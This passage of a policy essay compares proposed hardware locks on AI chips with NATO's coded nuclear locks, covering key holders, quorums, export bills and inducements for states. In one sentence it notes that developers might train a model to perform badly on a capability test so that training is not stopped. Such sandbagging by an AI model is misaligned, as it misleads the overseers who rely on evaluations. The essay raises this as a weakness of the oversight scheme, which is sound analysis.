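4. If the parties have chosen enforcement, the guarantee processor stops work that breaks a rule. Otherwise it only certifies what happened.
5. To change the rules, the named parties sign an update. The guarantee processor accepts no update without the required signatures, and it can block the chip if a new update does not arrive within, say, three months.
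6. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys. It can also burn out tiny fuses to destroy the AI chip.

The circuit in the last step is self-contained so that nobody can set it off remotely. Otherwise, a foreign key holder might be able to destroy a country's chips instead of just stopping them.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they expect very strong physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years to develop. Early versions might use modified network cards as guarantee processors, protected by ordinary locks, seals and cameras. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years after that estimate, the tool that NVIDIA is introducing abroad covers only a chip's identity and location.

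Even a perfect enclosure would leave some problems unsolved. A guarantee processor could detect that a model is searching software for security flaws, but not whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. A rule that stops training when a model becomes too capable depends on a capability test, and developers might train the model to do badly on it. Chips without the enclosure would remain in circulation, so Petrie and colleagues expect the system to govern only the largest AI projects.

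### Who could hold the key

None of the three mechanisms determines whose signature the chip accepts. For flexHEGs, Petrie and colleagues consider key holders ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states (a minimum number that must agree). The table compares five possible key holders for a lock that can stop a chip.

| Key holder | Who can deny use | Who can force a change of rules | Who can inspect the design |
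|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | The maker, or its government through the maker | The same | The maker, and anyone it chooses to show |
| The maker's government | That government | That government | That government and the maker |
| The host | The host | The host | The host, only if the maker discloses it |
| Maker's government and host together | Either one, if both must sign a permit; neither alone, if both must sign a stop order | Neither alone | Both, if they make it a condition |
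| A quorum of states | Any group large enough to block permits or order a stop | The required number of states | All members, if the design is open |

A company holding the key would have a commercial reason to keep its customers' chips running, but its government could override this with a law or an order. NVIDIA's location tool already lets customers prove where their chips are for audits by BIS. If NVIDIA held the key to a lock, a foreign buyer would have to assume that the US government could use it.

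A host that holds the key is safe from foreign interference and could use the lock to regulate its own companies. But the lock would then be useless to an exporter, and it would not reassure a rival, since the host could relax the rules at any time.

The effect of joint control depends heavily on whether the two governments must agree to run the chips or to stop them. If both must sign a permit before the chips can run, either can deny use, as under the dual-key arrangement for Thor missiles. The host gains a veto over what happens on its territory, but no assurance that its chips will keep running. If the chips run by default and only a joint order can stop them, the host has that assurance, but it can also block any action against itself. The American veto posed a similar difficulty for NATO's planned multilateral force.

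If a quorum of *m* out of *n* states must sign a permit, any *n* − *m* + 1 of them can block it by refusing. Among five states with a threshold of three, it takes three to cut off a chip owner. With a threshold of four it takes two, and if all five must sign, any one of them can do it. A high threshold therefore makes it easier to deny permits, although it does protect against misuse when the signatures are for an order to stop a chip.

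If updates expire, a minority of states can withhold their signatures to force a change in the rules. Suppose four of the five states must sign an update every three months. Two that wanted new rules could refuse to sign until the others gave in, and all the chips would stop if neither side gave in. The parties could avoid this by letting any one state renew the existing rules and requiring four signatures only to change them. But a friendly state could then keep a violator's chips running. The lock could still enforce its written rules, but the other states could not use it to punish anyone for breaking the wider agreement.

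Expiry is also needed to force new rules on an unwilling owner, who could otherwise disconnect the chip and keep using it under the old rules for years. Petrie and colleagues think requiring several major states to approve the rules would make it difficult for any one of them to abuse the system. But they acknowledge that a state able to manufacture its own chips could gradually leave the system by making unlocked ones. A quorum would therefore constrain countries without a chip industry more than the powers that designed it.

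The right to inspect the design matters to everyone who doesn't hold the key. A chip buyer who knew as little about the lock as allied crews knew about their American bombs could not rule out a hidden second key. Petrie and colleagues want the whole flexHEG design to be open, but published plans don't prove that a factory followed them. So they also propose that experts take sample chips apart and compare them with the plans, and that all the parties monitor production.

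### Where the comparison with warheads breaks down

A nuclear weapon deters attack while it sits in a bunker, so a PAL causes its host no disruption on an ordinary day. A data centre uses its chips all the time, so a faulty lock would interrupt paying customers' work at once, as would a key holder who wanted to apply pressure. Withholding a PAL code matters only in a war or a severe crisis, whereas a key holder could threaten to slow down a country's chips over a tariff. The key holder could also slow them by small amounts, which makes the threat more believable than a threat to abandon an ally.

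Chips also differ from the warheads in who holds them. American soldiers guarded the warheads and could take them away, as they did from French units in 1966, whereas a chip buyer owns the chip and keeps it in its own building, with no foreign guard. The hardest case for a PAL was a weapon already in the wrong hands. This is the normal case for a chip lock, because an uncooperative owner has the device from the first day and can study it for years. Chip locks therefore need much better protection against tampering than the early PALs had, or regular inspections to make up for weaker protection.

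A PAL only permits a weapon's use, while a chip lock can interrupt work already under way, repeatedly, over the life of the chip. A company whose chips stopped halfway through a training run would lose something it had paid for, whereas NATO's hosts had no right to use the warheads on their own. But stopping a chip doesn't undo what it has already produced, so the owner could copy a finished model to unlocked chips unless a flexHEG had kept the model encrypted from the start.

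Chip locks can also collect information about the country using them, which PALs did not. A location check reveals roughly where a country's chips are, and a flexHEG could certify a good deal about what they do. Even a check that cannot block any use of the chips might therefore worry a military user.

The last difference is that NATO's hosts and the United States feared the same enemy, while the parties to a chip lock may not share one. A lock on chips sold to an American ally would resemble the NATO arrangement fairly closely. But if the United States and China agreed to a lock, each would have to expect the other to use any power to stop its chips at the worst moment, perhaps at the start of a war. Rivals would have much less to fear from a flexHEG that only certifies compliance. Petrie and colleagues argue that this version would give states no coercive power they don't already have,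 although it would leave them to deal with any cheating themselves.

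## What could induce states to accept locked chips

Foreign buyers have begun to accept monitoring of the American AI chips they own, but the terms reported so far do not allow anyone outside the buyer's country to switch the chips off. These terms are still useful evidence, because a buyer that reports to American officials has given something up to get chips, as NATO's hosts did to get warheads. To get buyers to accept a lock, a supplier could offer access, protection, influence or savings. It could also put the same lock on its own chips, or refuse to sell chips without it.

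### Access to scarce chips

NATO host countries got nuclear weapons for their aircraft and missiles on condition that the warheads stayed in American custody. The closest AI counterpart is in the Gulf, where the United States cleared the export of 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips in November 2025 to G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. According to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Clears Export of 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell Chips*, a distributor's summary, both companies must meet security and reporting requirements monitored by BIS, the American export-control agency. They also may not re-export or resell the chips, or give unauthorised users indirect access to them.

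The reported conditions restrict who may use the chips but do not include a lock. If G42 broke the conditions, Washington's main sanction would be to refuse the next delivery. That threat is serious because AI chips become outdated quickly, and a company that wants to compete has to keep buying. A supplier therefore doesn't need a lock to discipline a customer that wants more chips. A lock would help most if a government seized a data centre or stopped caring about future deliveries.

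The Gulf governments may have wanted more than chips. The approval coincided with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's first visit to the United States since 2018, so standing in Washington may have mattered to the Saudis, as it did to Italian diplomats in 1958.

Petrie and colleagues make the best case for extending this kind of exchange to hardware. They suggest that the United States could allow more chips into countries with weaker security if the chips came in sealed, verifiable systems. The supplier would gain new markets, and the buyer would get chips it could not otherwise have. The American AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 was a partial precedent. It required certain data centres in a middle tier of countries to stop even their own employees from stealing American AI models. The Trump administration dropped the framework that May.

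American officials went on considering similar exchanges. 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes draft terms that depend on the size of the order, counted in chips equivalent to NVIDIA's GB300:

| Chips ordered | Draft conditions |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Simplified export process |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | Advance approval, an export licence and some openness about operations |
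| 200,000 or more | Direct investment in American AI data centres, with possible inspections and security assurances |

A draft shows what officials hoped buyers would accept, which may be more than buyers would agree to. Under these terms, the largest buyers would also have to invest in the United States and open their data centres to inspectors in return for access.

Smaller companies have less room to bargain. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that in May 2026 NVIDIA was offering Fleet Intelligence as a free service for monitoring the health and integrity of GPUs. Six months later NVIDIA made it the basis of its tracking requirement for foreign cloud companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners.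 A company might well have installed the free maintenance tool before NVIDIA required it. Similarly, NATO allies were already hosting American weapons when Kennedy decided to put coded locks on them.

The main objection is that access to chips works as an inducement only while chips are scarce and the supplier is ahead. A buyer that accepted a lock only to get chips would switch to another seller as soon as one offered a comparable unlocked chip.

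### Protection against AI-enabled attack

Most NATO hosts wanted above all to be defended. A chip supplier could promise to help defend a buyer against enemies that use AI models to find and exploit weaknesses in, say, a power grid. The supplier would need to promise specific help, such as early warning of newly discovered software flaws, access to its best defensive models, and spare computing power after an attack.

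The reported Gulf terms contain nothing like this. The closest proposal comes from Petrie and colleagues, who worry that AI could help terrorists acquire dangerous cyber or biological capabilities and propose giving less trusted countries private access to powerful models on secure chips. A country could use such a model to find its own weaknesses before terrorists do. This would help it defend itself but would not assure it that anyone would come to its aid.

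American troops made the nuclear promise more believable because an attack on the host would have killed Americans too. Shared computer systems might do the same for a promise to help against cyberattacks. If American companies ran data centres in the host country on the same chips and software as at home, an attacker who found a flaw would threaten both countries, and the supplier would want to repair it to protect itself. Such a promise would also be easier to test than extended deterrence, because cyberattacks are common and a buyer would soon find out whether help arrived.

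But a lock could weaken the defence that the host was supposed to get in return for accepting it. An attacker who stole the key holder's signing key might be able to shut down the host's chips just when the host needed them. The host would also have no protection against the key holder.

This inducement is probably weakest for the countries that would need it most. NATO members already have American protection, so a clause about AI would add only a little. Non-aligned countries would gain more, but the United States has less reason to commit to defending them. Even for allies, South Korea's experience in the 1970s suggests that soldiers on the ground matter more than stored equipment.

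### A vote on the rules

NATO's Nuclear Planning Group gave allies a part in planning without giving them control of the weapons. A chip agreement could go further and give a quorum of states a vote on every rule. Petrie and colleagues argue that even the most powerful members could not easily abandon such an agreement, so smaller states would have more reason to trust the powerful members' promises about their use of AI.

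A shared key could also give a host government a veto that didn't depend on anyone's goodwill, if every stop order needed its signature. Italy, with only its secret note of 1962, never had such a veto. It would protect the chips the host already had, but the supplier could still withhold repairs and new chips.

American policy is moving the other way, and foreign buyers have no vote on which chips they may receive. In its statement of 30 November 2026, NVIDIA expressed confidence in Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips may go to "countries of concern" and how many.

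Allies that make essential equipment fare slightly better. The MATCH Act, an American bill, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give partner countries 150 days to align their own export controls, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Negotiators also softened the rule on servicing restricted machines in China, so ASML would need American permission instead of facing an outright ban.

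A deadline gives a state much less say than a vote would, and it is unclear who obtained the concession. But the Netherlands has more bargaining power than it did in 1960, when it could not have built its own nuclear force. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands could plausibly ask for a share in the key in return for cooperating on equipment, though most countries have nothing comparable to offer.

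The United States may also see little reason to give other countries a vote while it feels sure of its lead. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that must consent to an agreement. They add that an agreement might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if the United States kept its lead through strong export controls and very good security. The United States would be more willing to give others a vote once its lead was shrinking, but by then other countries would need American chips less.

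### Cheaper computing and guaranteed models

Hosting American warheads cost far less than building a national force. Locked chips could offer a similar saving if they gave a country the use of advanced AI models that it could not afford to develop. Petrie and colleagues call one such arrangement "controlled deployment". It would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts its model so that only approved chips can decrypt it.
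2. The host installs those chips in its own data centre and runs the model there.
3. The host's users put questions to the model in private, without the developer seeing them.
4. The chips prevent the host from copying the model, changing it or removing its safeguards.
5. If the two sides have agreed that access is irrevocable, the developer cannot take it away later.

The last step matters most to a country that fears being cut off. The lock would then keep the host from stealing the model and the developer from withdrawing it. NATO's hosts had no such protection, since the United States could always remove a warhead or refuse to release it. Petrie and colleagues also include "irrevocably allowed workloads" among their possible basic rules. A hospital system or tax office might accept a locked chip if no later rule could block its ordinary work.

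Because AI models improve quickly, a permanent right to a model from two years ago might be worth little. The host would therefore want a right to future models as well, but no chip can force a developer to hand over a model it has not yet made. Permanent access also conflicts with the proposal's requirement that chips stop working if they don't receive a firmware update every few months. Whoever signs the updates could end the "irrevocable" access by withholding one, unless the designers exempted that use from the requirement.

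There is less sign of a discount on locked chips. NVIDIA gives Fleet Intelligence away, but a free monitoring tool doesn't make the chips cheaper. A government would give up little by offering faster licences. The draft American terms reserved the simplified process for orders of up to 1,000 chips, and officials could extend it to larger orders of locked chips. A buyer that had been waiting months for a licence might value faster approval more than a lower price.

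### The same lock on the supplier's chips

Kennedy's June 1962 order requiring locks on nuclear weapons in NATO covered American weapons as well as those meant for allies. A chip supplier could likewise lock the chips in its own data centres. This would matter most between rivals, because neither the United States nor China would restrain its own AI industry while the other remained unrestrained.

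Petrie and colleagues have modelled when such an agreement would hold. They conclude that it would be stable if three conditions were met:

- A state that broke the agreement would have at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race for dominance, because the others would notice quickly.
- The participants believed that uncoordinated development carried at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe.
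- They did not regard winning as much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power.

A simplified calculation shows how the three figures fit together. Say the agreement is worth 1 to each state, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. Breaking the agreement is then worth

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01,

or almost exactly the same as keeping it. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, the value of breaking the agreement falls to 0.90, and both sides do better by keeping it. If leaders put the risk at only 1 percent, the value rises to 1.11, and they are tempted to race.

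Whether states accept locked chips depends heavily on how dangerous their leaders believe AI is. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely unless major states come to think AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. Reciprocity can reassure a government that already wants restraint, but it won't persuade one that expects to win the AI race safely.

So far the United States has not offered reciprocity. NVIDIA's new requirement applies to cloud companies outside the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the chip bills, wants a tag on "any chip that leaves the United States", as Faisal quotes her. A foreign company would have to prove where its chips were, while an American competitor with the same chips at home would not. Tracking is meant to show whether chips have reached China without permission, so there is a practical reason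 not to require it for chips that stay in the United States. Even so, the unequal treatment is open to the same complaint about second-class members that Strauss raised.

If one government held every key, as the Americans did in NATO, the two sides would be unequal even with identical locks. To reassure a rival, the supplier would have to give up the power to unlock its own chips unilaterally.

### No unlocked chips for sale

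Under American law, NATO's host countries could accept nuclear weapons in American custody or get none from the United States. Congress could similarly allow chip exports only with a lock. Three bills now before Congress would tighten control over chips, but as reported, none would require a lock that can stop a chip from working.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
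| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block other advanced-chip licences |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment |

The Chip Security Act is the bill most relevant to locks. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 and said the necessary technology already existed. The bill could become law without any change to the hardware, because inspections could satisfy it. According to Newsroom America, statements from companies could also satisfy it.

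None of the three bills was law in early December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time on 3 December. This was the last approval needed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, so they will probably pass, but the text can still change. In 2025 NVIDIA, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

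NVIDIA's position is weaker this year. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that lawmakers thought the bills more likely to pass after allegations that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. On 3 December, Huang told Scott's committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He maintained that NVIDIA had obeyed the export rules.

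Pressure of this kind could be much stronger than anything Washington used in NATO. Norway refused American warheads and kept American protection, whereas a country that refused locked chips would get no American chips. It might rent computing power from a data centre abroad, but the Commerce Department's new remote access rules are closing that route. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) identifies Malaysia and Singapore as subject to those rules, which NVIDIA is applying worldwide.

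The pressure lasts only as long as buyers have no other supplier, and it gives them a strong reason to look for one. The present bills would also make it harder to use locks with China. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips there even if the chips had locks, so Beijing could not get better chips by accepting a lock.

### China and the H20

The Trump administration effectively banned sales to China of NVIDIA's H20, a chip less advanced than the company's best, then allowed them again in mid-2025. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip (hidden ways for an outsider to get in) and provide proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

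Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's two main grounds. The first was that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and the second was that unnamed American experts had said NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Neither ground is evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. But the Chip Security Act, while still only a bill, had already given China a reason to distrust chips that were on sale.

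Within two weeks Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20 at all. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that officials had sent notices to a range of firms and warned most strongly against using the chip for government or national security work. De Gaulle made a similar distinction when he refused American custody of nuclear weapons in France but accepted it for French troops in Germany.

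Beijing may have had other motives. It wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare helps with that. The summons may also have been a bargaining move in its trade dispute with Washington. Neither motive rules out a sincere fear of backdoors or makes that fear unreasonable.

By December 2026 both the American and Chinese governments were restricting the trade. Faisal reports that NVIDIA had stopped selling the H200 in China, although it could get American licences for it, and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country. It still made $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips, so Chinese buyers had evidently not given up American hardware altogether.

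### The case against any foreign key

A government has a strong case for refusing a foreign lock even if it trusts the present key holder. The lock will last as long as the chip, but the next election may change who holds the key. A president who promised to use the lock only against smugglers could be succeeded by one who used it in a dispute over tariffs. By then the host's hospitals, banks and ministries might depend on the locked chips, and the threat of disabling them could be enough to win concessions. Buyers of locked chips face the problem de Gaulle raised with Eisenhower in 1959, that nobody could predict American policy far ahead.

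The host also has to worry that someone might steal the key. This was NVIDIA's central argument in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which it published in August 2025, five days after the Chinese summons. The company said its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches. It called such a switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because a single weakness could let an attacker disable machines all over the world. NVIDIA's GPUs are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres, so the damage could go well beyond AI companies.

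NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government was meant to be able to decrypt messages with stored keys. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with the system, and government access alone made users distrust it. NVIDIA compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

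The company had a commercial reason to say this, because its Chinese sales were at risk. Its argument is convincing against a secret switch that works by remote command. It applies less well to an openly documented lock, limited to data-centre chips, that several governments must agree to use. Such a lock would not affect the medical scanners, and a thief would have to steal several keys. But it would still give chips a way to fail that ordinary chips don't have, and the owner would bear the consequences of any mistake.

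NVIDIA distinguished hardware switches from "optional software features, controlled by the user". Fleet Intelligence is software, but some foreign cloud companies are now required to use it. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes the November programme as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. At the Senate hearing, Jim Banks, the Republican sponsor of the AI Overwatch Act, complained that NVIDIA had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and now claimed to support it. NVIDIA has accepted reporting on where chips are, but it has not announced any mechanism for stopping them. A cautious buyer could still conclude that the company will drop its objections if Congress pushes hard enough.

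### European plans for independent computing

European governments want computing that no foreign power can control, but "sovereign" computing can mean keeping data at home, having a local company run the data centre, or using chips that the country designs and makes itself. Only the last would protect a country completely from a lock that a foreign chipmaker had built in.

NVIDIA sells the first two. Its regional partners run what the company calls AI clouds, which NVIDIA promotes to governments as a way to support "sovereign controls" and local legal requirements. A government that uses one can keep foreign companies away from its data but still depends on an American company for the processors. Messmer drew a similar distinction about Britain's Polaris force, which he considered politically but not technically independent.

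The European Union has also tried to make more of its own chips. Its 2023 Chips Act set a target of a fifth of world production by 2030, but the EU's auditors judged in 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to reach that target. That same year, Germany inaugurated JUPITER, a European supercomputer that runs on about 24,000 NVIDIA chips. Europe's ambition resembles France's in 1958, but its hardware is still mostly American.

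European governments can therefore ask for better terms more easily than they can refuse. They could demand the right to inspect the design and a rule that nobody can stop a chip in Europe without a European signature. ASML gives them some bargaining power, although the Dutch government would have to be willing to use it for its neighbours.

### Domestic chips as a force de frappe

The obvious alternative for a state that rejects foreign locks is to build its own chip industry, as France built its own nuclear force. The French force was expensive and took until at least 1974 to become a credible deterrent, but American protection covered France in the meantime.

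A state that builds its own AI chips has a harder task in one respect than France had with nuclear weapons. A nuclear force only has to threaten more damage than the enemy is willing to suffer, so France's could be much smaller than the Soviet Union's. A state's AI chips have to compete directly with its rivals' better ones. If its chips are half as fast, it needs twice as many, along with more electricity and buildings, and its rivals will have improved theirs before it catches up.

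China also depends more on foreign suppliers than France did. Its chip factories use machines that need regular servicing, which the MATCH Act would restrict. If the Dutch and Japanese cooperated, Washington could interfere with a Chinese factory years after it opened.

In 2025 China was getting AI chips both from its own manufacturers and from smugglers. That June Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year. The estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 averages more than 225,000 a year. If both figures were right, smugglers supplied China with at least as many AI chips as Huawei did. Chinese production has probably grown since, so the comparison may no longer hold.

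Chips have one clear advantage over bombs as an outside option, which is that people buy them. France's force earned nothing directly, while a Chinese chipmaker has a large home market, and the government enlarges it whenever it tells companies to avoid NVIDIA. American export bans help as well, by removing the strongest competitor. If Chinese makers eventually have chips to spare, they could sell them without an American lock to countries that dislike one. NATO's hosts had no second supplier of that kind in the 1950s. (A buyer might, of course, suspect a Chinese lock instead.)

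A country that cannot make its own chips could keep a reserve of unlocked chips, perhaps older ones, for its armed forces and essential services, and buy locked chips for everything else. The reserve would not make the country competitive in AI, but, like a small nuclear force, it would make the threat of being cut off much less frightening.

### Terms that different states might accept

A state's alternatives to accepting locked chips and its relationship with the supplier probably matter more than any single inducement. There is no public agreement yet on a lock that can stop a chip, so the last two columns below are inferences from NATO's history and from the monitoring that chip buyers have accepted so far.

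| Type of state | Outside option | Terms it might accept (inference) | Terms it would probably refuse (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close ally, such as the Netherlands or Japan | Weak in AI chips, but some bargaining power through chipmaking equipment | Location checks; a lock of open design, also fitted to American chips, that needs the ally's signature to stop a chip on its soil | A secret lock, or one that Washington could use alone against public services |
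| Non-aligned buyer, such as the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia | Renting chips abroad while the rules allow it; Chinese chips if they become available | Reporting and a ban on resale; perhaps long permits, in return for assured deliveries and lasting access to models | Short permits that the supplier could withhold in an unrelated dispute |
| Rival producer, such as China | Its own chips, with smuggled ones in the meantime | Certification without enforcement, on equal terms, with hardware that both sides can inspect | Any lock with an American key, and any shared lock that the United States could block or trigger alone |
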